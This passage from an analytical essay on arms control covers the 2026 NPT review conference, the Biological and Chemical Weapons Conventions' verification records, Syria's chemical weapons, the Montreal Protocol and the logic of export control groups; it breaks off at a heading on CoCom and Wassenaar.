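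### The review conference and the referral

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and the 2026 conference in New York ended without agreement on 22 May. The final draft included a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and never put the draft forward.

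The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to fail, and Viet called the failure "disastrous for this regime". That seems too strong, because the treaty stays in force whether or not its members agree on a document, and no state left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Even so, the 2026 dispute was more central to the treaty than the earlier two, which concerned a proposed conference on the Middle East and a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation. In 2026, members could not agree on whether the main offence was Iran's lack of cooperation or the bombing of sites under inspection.

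On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight countries abstaining. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed any non-compliance on the attacks. The attacks explain why inspectors have not reached the bombed sites, but not the uranium traces, which the IAEA was investigating long before the war.

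The 2006 referral led to sanctions because Russia and China went along with them. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), action is unlikely this time because both countries can veto it and both joined Iran in condemning the resolution. The treaty's rules were the same in both years, so the difference was the great powers' willingness to enforce them together. This supports Coe and Vaynman's view that the treaty depends on collusion among the great powers. It also gives reason to doubt that an estimate based on the years before 2000 still holds.

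The nuclear powers still have motives to enforce the treaty. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, lists keeping the nuclear club exclusive, better control over the risk of escalation, and more influence over allies. These shared interests have not united them over Iran.

### What other governments may conclude

The obvious lesson of Libya and Iran is that a state without a bomb can be attacked, while North Korea, which has one, has been left alone. NPT membership does not protect a state from attack either, since Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and one in Syria in 2007, when both countries were members.

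But selection biases these comparisons too. Israel and the United States attacked members they suspected of wanting a bomb, not members in general. North Korea deterred an American attack in 1994 with artillery, twelve years before it tested a nuclear weapon, so the bomb can't explain all of its safety. And in 2003 Gaddafi gave up equipment, not a working bomb. If he had kept the equipment, Libya might have had a bomb by 2011, but he would have had to avoid being caught for eight years, and the United States and Britain were already watching.

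Other governments will also ask whether Iran was attacked for breaking the rules or despite keeping them, because a threat of force deters cheating only if honest members are safer than cheats. Suppose an attack would do a state 10 units of harm and a bomb would bring it 4 units of benefit. If cheats face a 60% risk of attack and honest members face none, cheating adds 6 units of expected harm, so the state complies. If honest members face a 40% risk and cheats still face 60%, cheating adds only 2 units, which is less than the bomb's benefit, so the state has reason to cheat.

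A government that thinks Iran was attacked for cheating can still believe that honest members are safe, but one that thinks Israel and the United States would have attacked anyway has less reason to comply and a strong reason to hide its programme better. There is evidence for both views. The first attack came the day after the board's finding, which makes it look like enforcement. But the board had found that Iran failed to cooperate, not that it had a bomb, and neither the board nor the Security Council had authorised force.

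Iran has not decided whether to leave the NPT. In September its lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw, while Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that the decision would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of withdrawal an "unavoidable necessity". Rezaei's council would make the decision, and the supreme leader would have the final say, according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

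Iran's hesitation to leave the treaty is some evidence that membership still constrains it. If Iran gave the required three months' notice, its enemies would have reason to suspect that it was about to build a bomb, and three months to attack first. Leaving would also weaken Iran's complaint that they bombed the facilities of an NPT member. But Iran already has much of what it would gain by leaving, because inspectors cannot see its uranium. It can therefore remain a member on paper for a long time without anyone learning through the treaty what it is doing.

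## The Biological Weapons Convention: wide membership without verification

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has never had inspectors. It opened for signature in April 1972 as the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, and almost every state has since joined. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, but it was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme within about two years of signing.

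### Why the ban was easy to accept

Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, as well as equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. The ban depends on purpose rather than a fixed list of pathogens, so it covers those not yet discovered. Depending on purpose also makes violations hard to recognise. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and an inspector who found it would still have to work out what it was for.

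The United States gave up very little by joining the convention. In November 1969 President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stocks destroyed, without asking any other country to do the same. Many of his advisers thought the weapons had little military value. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, wind and sunlight make their effects unpredictable, and an epidemic could spread back to the attacker. Biological weapons were also cheap, so the United States didn't want to draw poorer countries' attention to them. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that a cloud of germs could cover a very large area, but the United States had thousands of nuclear warheads and didn't need biological weapons as well.

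In Barrett's terms, the United States was a state that would hold back regardless of what others did. Britain had already given up its own offensive programme, and when it proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968, it said verification was not technically possible. Nixon's government had less reason to insist on verification because it had already disarmed without any. Members had to destroy any stocks within nine months, but they did not have to admit inspectors, declare their laboratories or pay for an agency.

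The convention took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 parties and four signatories that have not ratified, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The four signatories are Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria. Israel has never signed. Egypt has long refused to fully join such treaties while Israel stays outside the NPT. A state can find it worthwhile to withhold ratification as a bargaining chip even when a treaty requires little of its members.

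### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a prominent biologist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new ones. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind during the decades when the state backed Trofim Lysenko's crank theories, and military money was a way to catch up. In 1973 the leadership approved a large new programme. Much of it ran through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made drugs and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

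The American renunciation of biological weapons made cheating more attractive, because the Soviet Union could now be the only superpower that had them. Some Soviet officials apparently didn't believe the renunciation, and managers told their scientists that the Americans were cheating too. Biopreparat's civilian work provided good cover for the weapons program.

Reciprocity could not do much to restrain the Soviet Union either, because the United States had unilaterally renounced its biological weapons and did not want them back. The renunciation made the treaty easy for the United States to join, but it also removed the most natural punishment for breaking it, which was to rearm. Under the payoffs in the earlier example of two rivals, a state that cheated would keep receiving 5 per period if its rival never rearmed, compared with 3 for complying, so the Soviet Union would gain from cheating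 however quickly the Americans found out. Only other penalties, such as sanctions or the loss of other arms agreements, could have changed this.

That argument only works if the weapons were useful to the Soviet Union, and they may not have been. They could not deter anyone while they were secret, and historians still do not know exactly how the army meant to use them. The scientists and officers who ran the programme gained budgets and careers from it whether or not it made the country safer.

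### An outbreak, a defector and a veto

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980, the United States asked for an explanation under Article V of the convention, which requires members to consult each other about problems, and received the same answer. Several American scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the US government in 1969 to renounce biological weapons. Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992, when they found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. By then, outsiders had argued for thirteen years about whether the deaths were evidence of a violation.

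People who had worked in the wider programme revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme in detail. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the case as a failure of detection and attributes it to the lack of verification and too much reliance on self-reporting.

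Detection was only part of the problem, because the British and American governments did not use the treaty even after Pasechnik told them about the Soviet program. They raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, whose cooperation they wanted on German reunification and nuclear arms. Article VI allowed them to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

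No state filed a complaint with the UN Security Council under Article VI until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of doing military biological work in Ukraine. Russia and China voted for an investigation; the United States, Britain and France voted against it; and the other ten members abstained. Most governments thought the accusation baseless, but the procedure gave the United States no way to disprove it.

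Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive biological weapons programme in 1992 and agreed with the United States and Britain to visit each other's sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s after the three governments failed to agree on access to military laboratories, and Russia's main military laboratories have stayed closed to foreign inspectors. The US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

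### The protocol that the United States rejected

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of Iraq's programme after the 1991 Gulf War persuaded members to negotiate a legally binding protocol on verification. The Ad Hoc Group began work in 1995, and by early 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages.

Each member would have declared its biodefence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine factories and certain other work with dangerous germs. Staff from a new international organisation would have made short, pre-announced visits to randomly chosen declared sites, and the host would have decided how much they saw. A member that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation of a site or an unusual outbreak, and the organisation's executive council would have decided whether it went ahead.

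In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text and that no redrafting would fix it. He argued that it would not help catch cheats and that it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". American officials also feared that it would weaken controls on exports of biological equipment.

With biology, an inspection protocol can be both too weak and too intrusive, though critics called it inconsistent to make both complaints. Visitors to a drug factory may see many valuable trade secrets but nothing that shows whether the plant makes weapons or vaccines. Suppose a cheating state declares 50 sites, one of which conceals weapons work, and inspectors visit five at random each year. If they have a one-in-four chance of noticing the work when they visit the right site, the chance of detection is 2.5%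 a year, well below the 11% per period that Coe and Vaynman's condition required in the earlier example. Random visits to declared sites would never find weapons work at an undeclared one.

The numbers are invented, and they don't account for the best argument for the protocol, that declarations make lies easier to check. Before 1989, a foreign government that spotted a large fermentation plant in Kazakhstan could only guess at its purpose. Under the protocol, failing to declare a plant that met the criteria would itself have been a violation, and a satellite photograph or a defector's account could have been grounds for an investigation.

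The American drug industry would tolerate investigations based on strong evidence but opposed routine visits. A company's advantage may lie in a particular strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows, and a visitor might take a sample of the strain or write down the conditions. Companies also worried that an accusation would damage them even if inspectors later cleared them. Britain and several other countries ran trial visits and concluded that firms could protect their secrets. The risk therefore seems to have been manageable, though the trials were an easy test because the inspectors were friendly.

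Wasil and colleagues attribute the American rejection to commercial secrecy, but the government also had secret biological projects. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market. The government said both projects were defensive. The purpose-based ban may allow them, but they would have been awkward to explain in a declaration.

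Other governments disliked the text too. Iran, China and some others wanted the protocol to restrain Western export controls, and Russia wanted lists and thresholds that might have narrowed the ban. The group worked by consensus, so the protocol could have failed even without the American refusal. Because of that refusal, the other governments never had to say whether they would have accepted it.

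### Where the talks stand in December 2026

Members did not seriously return to verification for two decades. In 2022 they set up a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures". The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats this mandate, which also requires the group to decide everything by consensus. The mandate asked the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but it did not finish.

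In February 2026 delegates broadly agreed that the convention's 2027 review conference should create another group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification, but they disagreed about its scope. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy their stocks. Others wanted to include Article X, under which members promise to exchange biological technology for peaceful purposes. In their view, a rich country that refuses to export equipment may also be breaking the treaty.

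CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" again in August. A United Nations transcript of the last day records that the Netherlands brokered a compromise, under which the new group would discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins, and equipment and means of delivery. These headings follow Article I and leave the experts free to decide what verification would involve.

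By the end of August, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the report at least informally, but none of that agreement is final unless they accept the whole report. Export controls were among the hardest issues left to settle, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the whole process "risks imploding" (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)).

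The last scheduled session began in Geneva on 7 December and is due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that a path towards stronger compliance and verification was still under discussion when the session opened. If the session succeeds, the review conference will still have to approve the new group, which will then start discussing what Tóth's text already set out in detail in 2001.

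The United States has shown interest in verification that does not rely on inspectors. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his government would develop an AI system to verify the convention, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an American and German event in August on using AI to implement it. Software might spot suspicious patterns in trade or scientific publications, but it would still be difficult to distinguish peaceful work from weapons work, and people would have to visit the sites the software flagged.

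### Many members, little assurance

States learn very little about a neighbour when it joins the BWC. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but only about half do, and nobody checks the reports. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would call the treaty shallow for most members, because they did not want biological weapons and so had little to give up. It was deep for the Soviet Union, which did want them, and it failed to stop the Soviet weapons programme.

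The wide membership now makes the treaty harder to strengthen. States joined on the understanding that nobody would inspect them, and under the consensus rule any one of them can block inspections. A smaller group of states could adopt an inspection protocol among themselves, but the states they most want to inspect would probably stay out.

The BWC's low demands can't fully explain its wide membership, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and still has 193 members. Weak terms made the BWC quick to negotiate in 1971, when neither superpower would have accepted intrusive inspections. But later experience suggests that many BWC members would have joined a stricter treaty if the great powers had backed it.

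Defenders of the BWC reply that it works by making the weapons illegitimate. CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. No government today says that it has them or claims a right to them, whereas most nuclear-armed states boast about their weapons. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn from the treaty on three months' notice, but it chose to hide an enormous programme behind civilian institutes, which suggests that open possession would have had disadvantages. Because the treaty banned the weapons, Britain and the United States could accuse Gorbachev of breaking a promise when they confronted him.

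The record of other states is more mixed. South Africa joined in 1975 and ran a secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq signed in 1972 but ratified only after its defeat in 1991, and by then it had filled bombs with anthrax and botulinum toxin. In the late 1980s American officials suspected about ten countries of having programmes, up from four when the treaty was signed. The State Department now publicly accuses only Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, though it has doubts about China and Iran. Intelligence estimates from different decades are a poor basis for a trend, but the rise came while the ban was in force, so the norm alone did not prevent it. Part of the later fall has causes other than the norm, including Iraq's defeat and the end of apartheid.

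The weapons' military drawbacks also explain some of the restraint, as they did for Nixon. If states have held back mainly because of the norm, the ban should hold up reasonably well as biotechnology improves. But if the main reason is that germs are slow and unpredictable, the ban will weaken as engineers learn to make them faster and more reliable. The Soviet leadership gave in to the temptation of such improvements in 1973, relying on a promise from its biologists.

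## The Chemical Weapons Convention: trade penalties, inspections and help with the costs

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, even though chemistry is also dual-use. It also penalizes states that stay out by forbidding members to sell them certain chemicals, whereas the NPT lets members trade with outsiders.

The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. Members must destroy all their chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that they do. These duties are the same for every member, unlike those of the NPT (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2018), so no state had to accept a lower status to join.

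### Lists of chemicals and two kinds of inspection

The ban covers any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, so a state may use chlorine to treat water but not to fill a bomb. Three lists, called schedules, determine what members must report and what they may sell to non-members. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe how the lists work.

| List | Examples | Civilian uses | Sales to non-members |
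|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Few or none | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, DMMP | Textile dyeing, flame retardants | Banned since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | Plastics, cosmetics, cement | Allowed if the buyer's government certifies the use |

Schedule 2 affects outsiders most, because industry uses these chemicals and some can be made into a weapon in a single step. Thiodiglycol, for example, is the main ingredient used to make mustard gas. The ban covers purchases from outsiders as well as sales to them. It began three years after the treaty did, which gave states time to join before they lost any trade.

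Members declare the plants that handle listed chemicals, and the OPCW inspects some of them each year. Inspectors compare records and equipment with the declaration and may take samples. The agency planned 200 industry inspections for 2025 and 241 for 2027, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). Members have declared roughly 5,000 industrial sites, so the average plant is inspected about once every twenty years, though inspectors visit riskier plants more often.

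Routine inspections would rarely catch a state that hid its weapons work at an undeclared site. The treaty therefore lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Wasil and colleagues note that the host cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, and it must do so within twelve hours. The host can still keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, which gives it some time to hide things.

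No member has requested a challenge inspection. A government that demanded one and found nothing would look foolish, and it might face a demand in return. The threat of one may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how well a challenge inspection would work against a host determined to hide a violation.

### How the cost of staying out grows

The OPCW has 193 members. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Eight members declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, nearly all of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last of these declared weapons in July 2023.

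In the earlier example based on Barrett's model, joining became the better choice once the penalty on outsiders exceeded 3. The CWC's penalty rises with membership, because each new member must stop trading in the listed chemicals with outsiders. Suppose each member adds 0.05 to the penalty. With 40 members the penalty is 2, and a state still does better outside. With 65 members it is 3.25, and joining is better.

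The treaty needed 65 ratifications to take effect, but no particular state had to be among them. (The figure of 0.05 is invented, so the match means nothing.) In practice, which states have joined matters a great deal, because a trade ban that includes Germany and Japan hurts an outsider much more than one that includes only countries with no chemical industry. An outsider that trades little loses little in either case.

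### The American vote in 1997

The United States had already decided to give up its chemical weapons. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy most of them, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush promised to destroy the rest once a treaty took effect. The Senate therefore argued mostly about inspections, trade and what other countries would do.

President Clinton needed 67 of the 100 senators to ratify the treaty. His government expected a vote in September 1996 but called it off after Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, came out against ratification. The treaty did not yet have the 65 ratifications it needed to take effect, so rejecting it then would have changed nothing for American companies. On 31 October Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which started a 180-day countdown to the treaty taking effect. After that, the Senate could decide only whether the United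 States would be a member when the treaty began. No government has faced that choice over the test-ban treaty, which cannot take effect until every listed state ratifies it.

Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, led the opposition. Opponents argued that the states they feared most, such as Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria, would not join, and that inspectors could not find a small hidden stockpile. They thought foreign inspectors might steal trade secrets or search American businesses without a warrant. They also objected to two articles that promise members help with defences against chemical attack and freer trade in chemicals, because Iran could claim both.

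Supporters replied that the United States was destroying its own weapons regardless, so staying out would preserve no military option. This answered the complaint about hostile states outside the treaty fairly well, since they would have been just as dangerous without it. The complaint about hidden stockpiles was stronger, as Syria later showed. Clinton answered the objection about technology by promising in writing to withdraw if other members used the two articles to spread chemical weapons. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval and voted 74 to 26 in favour on 24 April 1997, five days before the treaty took effect. All 45 Democrats supported ratification, and the Republicans split 29 to 26.

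The chemical industry wanted the treaty. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, its main trade group, estimated that the United States could lose as much as $600 million a year in export sales by staying out. American companies would have lost their Schedule 2 customers in member states in 2000, and buyers of other chemicals might have switched to suppliers they could buy from with less paperwork. The association was lobbying for ratification, and its estimate amounted to only about 1% of American chemical exports, which were worth about $60 billion a year.

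The threat of trade penalties was believable even against the United States, the world's largest economy, because German and Japanese chemical companies would have picked up some of the sales that American companies lost.

Industry support made it easier for Republicans to vote for a treaty that many conservatives disliked. But it can't fully explain the result, because the industry had supported the treaty as firmly in September 1996, when the vote collapsed. Between then and the final vote, Clinton won the election and made concessions, and Dole changed his mind, endorsing the treaty the day before the vote. The fixed starting date probably mattered too, because it meant the losses the industry had predicted would begin on a known date.

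The Senate's approval required concessions on inspections. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. A state with something to hide could claim the same exceptions.

Other governments had been watching the Senate. China completed its ratification the day after the vote, and Russia, Iran and Pakistan followed in the autumn. These states faced the same trade penalties before and after the vote, so the timing fits the idea that states join when they expect their rivals to be bound as well.

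### How companies protected their secrets

Chemical companies accepted routine inspections partly because they had helped to write the rules. In the 1980s Iraq made poison gas with ingredients it had bought from Western firms, and the chemical industry wanted to distance itself from such weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association set up a group, led by Will Carpenter of Monsanto, to advise American negotiators. Companies from several countries also met the diplomats in Geneva and opened plants for trial inspections, which helped to establish what an inspector needed to see. When routine inspections were later proposed for biological weapons, drug companies opposed them.

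Much of what the companies wanted went into an annex on confidential information. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that this annex is as legally binding as the articles. The OPCW may ask only for the information it needs, its staff must sign secrecy agreements that outlast their employment, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks.

The treaty also protects secrets inside the plant. At many Schedule 2 sites, the government and the OPCW agree in advance on what inspectors may see. During a challenge inspection, the host can cover equipment, switch off computer screens and put papers away. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the hidden items have nothing to do with weapons.

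This compromise is easier in chemistry than in biology. A chemical company's secret is often its catalyst, or the temperature and pressure at which a reaction works best, and an inspector can usually test for a banned substance without learning any of that. At a drug company, the secret may be the microbe that the inspector wants to examine. The protections also help cheats, because an inspector can't tell from a screen over a piece of equipment whether it hides a trade secret or a violation.

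### Foreign money for Russian destruction

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world. It joined in November 1997, when its government was struggling to pay wages and pensions, and said it could not destroy the weapons within the treaty's ten-year deadline without help.

The United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye, near Russia's border with Kazakhstan. The depot there held nearly two million shells filled with nerve agent, many small enough for one person to carry. Germany paid for much of Russia's first destruction plant, at Gorny, which opened in December 2002. Britain, Canada, Italy and others contributed equipment, power lines and other infrastructure, though Russia paid most of the total cost.

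Barrett doubted side payments because someone has to make the donors pay, and this was a problem at Shchuchye. The US Congress blocked construction money for about two years because it wanted Russia to account fully for its stockpile and spend more of its own money, and it wanted other countries to contribute. The donors eventually paid out of self-interest, because they feared that thieves or terrorists would get hold of the shells. Most of the help came in stages, as buildings and equipment, so Russia could not take the payment and keep the weapons.

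Russia missed its deadlines but finished destroying its declared stockpile in September 2017, and the OPCW verified the destruction. The United States took almost six years longer, largely because of local opposition to incinerators and a slow switch to other methods, so money was evidently not the only obstacle.

Foreign funding could help destroy only the chemical weapons Russia had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying them, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it. The following year, members added such agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the treaty's lists of chemicals since it began.

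The payments fit the Chayeses' view that states often break treaties because they lack the means to comply. Russia had little use for its ageing shells and needed help destroying them. If Britain is right about Salisbury, Russia also kept a small chemical weapons capability that it wanted, and more help with destruction would not have changed that.

### Syria: joining under threat

Syria joined to avoid an American attack. On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. President Obama prepared air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria acceded on 14 September, the day the United States and Russia agreed on the terms. In Verdier's model, harsher treatment of outsiders brings in more reluctant states, which are then harder to keep from cheating, and Syria is an extreme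 example.

The threat led Syria to declare about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which foreign ships carried away in 2014 during a civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that other countries destroyed all of these chemicals and that Syria destroyed all 27 of its declared production plants.

But Syria's declaration was incomplete. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* describes United Nations and OPCW investigations that found Syrian forces used chlorine and later sarin after Syria joined the convention. Syria and Russia denied this. Chlorine was convenient because it is on none of the convention's lists and every country needs it to purify water.

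Inspectors noticed the gaps early. They have raised 26 issues about the declaration since 2014, and had resolved only seven by May 2026. They knew that the declaration was false, but they did not find the missing bombs until a different government helped them look. The OPCW's director-general was therefore only partly right when he said in November 2025 that the former government had "continuously but unsuccessfully tried to mislead" the agency.

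Syria kept using chemical weapons after it was caught. Russia, its ally, protected it with a veto in the UN Security Council. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in April 2017, but the OPCW's investigators attributed two chlorine attacks in early 2018 to Syrian forces. The United States, Britain and France fired more missiles in response to the second. In April 2021 the OPCW's members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organization, the Oman Observer reported. It was the first time any member had lost these rights. In November 2023 the members also agreed to restrict sales of chemicals to Syria, according to the OPCW (2023), a penalty like those the treaty had designed for countries that didn't join. President Bashar al-Assad was fighting to stay in power, which mattered far more to him than a vote in the OPCW.

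Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors back in. Syria had declared 26 locations linked to chemical weapons, but the OPCW has information about more than 100 others. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders have disappeared from a site near Aleppo, and the Syrian army is investigating how.

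*Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reported that the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July 2026. In late May, Syria had still not completed any of the steps that members had originally required for this. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) had allowed the Council to act on "any progress made", and stated that this would not set a precedent. Syria therefore got its vote back for cooperating, before it had fully complied. That seems reasonable for a government that inherited the violation and says it lacks the money and equipment to correct it, but a future violator might still hope for the same leniency.

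In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first destruction it had verified in Syria since 2014 (Ibrahim (2026), in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of the first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta (2026), in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*).

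Syria's new leaders have other reasons to cooperate. They want better relations with the West, and Newsday reports that the United States announced Syria's removal from its list of state sponsors of terrorism a day before the Council's vote. The change of government has done more to uncover the hidden weapons than twelve years of inspections and penalties. The treaty still helped, because its obligations bound the new government from the start and the inspectors already knew which of the old government's answers to doubt.

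### Egypt, Israel and the other holdouts

Egypt has never signed the CWC and has not ratified the BWC, in both cases because Israel has not joined the NPT. Withholding agreement on one subject to win a concession on another is called linkage. Egypt used poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and outsiders do not know whether it still has any. Even if it has none, joining the CWC would mean giving up leverage, so a trade penalty would have to cost Egypt more than that leverage is worth to it.

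Israel signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. Its governments have said that their neighbours must join and comply first. Libya, Iraq and Syria have all since joined, which weakens this argument. However, Syria used gas while a member, which gave Israel a reason to distrust such promises. Israel also has nuclear secrets to protect. If it ratified, a hostile member could demand a challenge inspection at Dimona, the centre of its undeclared nuclear programme, and claim to be looking for nerve gas. The transparency–security trade-off can therefore keep a state out of a treaty on one weapon because inspections might expose secrets about another.

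Egypt has refused to join the Convention until Israel joins the NPT, but this has not obviously helped it. In 1993 Egypt urged other Arab states to stay out too, but nearly all of them eventually joined, and Israel is no closer to joining the NPT. Still, if Egypt joined now, it would get nothing in return for more than thirty years of holding out.

The trade penalties are too weak to change either government's mind. Schedule 2 chemicals are a small part of world trade, and both countries can still buy Schedule 3 chemicals with a certificate. Members could ban those sales too, but their own exporters would lose business. North Korea, which South Korea believes has several thousand tonnes of chemical weapons, trades so little that a ban would hardly matter. South Sudan has no known chemical weapons, and the OPCW invited its foreign minister to the 2025 conference, hoping it would join.

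### The Montreal Protocol, where trade bans worked better

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals such as CFCs, which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so the first members would not have to make cuts while most of the world carried on as before. It took effect in January 1989.

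From 1990, members stopped importing the chemicals from non-members. They later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and banned imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose both supplies and customers. Poorer countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to cover their added costs. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992, and every country is now a member.

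The trade bans removed the benefit of staying out, and the fund made membership affordable. Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which had no comparable penalty for outsiders. The ozone problem was also easier to solve, because companies soon found substitutes for CFCs at a tolerable price.

The comparison with arms control fails when a member cheats. Around 2013, factories in eastern China began making a banned CFC again. Scientists detected it in the air and published their findings in 2018, and emissions then fell. The delay did some harm to the ozone layer, but it gave China no power over its neighbours, and nobody needed to make CFCs in self-defence. If a rival had spent those five years secretly making nerve gas, members who kept to the treaty might not have found out until it was used against them in war. A government is much less likely to accept a military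 disadvantage in return for access to a market than to accept more expensive refrigerators.

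## Export control groups: why suppliers restrain their own sales

Governments can slow the spread of a weapon by agreeing not to sell the means of making it. They do this through export control groups, in which the countries that want to buy have no say. Every supplier is safer if a dangerous technology does not spread, but each may earn the most by selling while the others refuse.

Suppose three countries make a machine that a hostile state wants. The buyer will spend 9 in total, divided equally among the countries that sell. Once it has the machine, all three suppliers are less safe. The table shows what one supplier gets if it values its lost safety at 5 or at 10.

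| What the suppliers do | Loss of 5 | Loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All three refuse | 0 | 0 |
| This one sells, the others refuse | 4 | −1 |
| All three sell | −2 | −7 |
| This one refuses, the others sell | −5 | −10 |

If the loss is 5, a supplier does better by selling, no matter what the others do. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only reciprocity or a penalty can prevent the sale. If the loss is 10, each supplier would rather refuse if the other two do, as in the stag hunt. But if one of them sells, refusing no longer protects anyone, and the other two may as well sell too.

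A single seller can therefore undo everyone else's restraint. In Barrett's example, each state's restraint did some good by itself, but an export control group works only if every main supplier joins. It hardly needs anyone else, so it can be small. A supplier that is friendly with the buyer is difficult to restrain, because selling may not make it any less safe.

### From CoCom to Wassenaar

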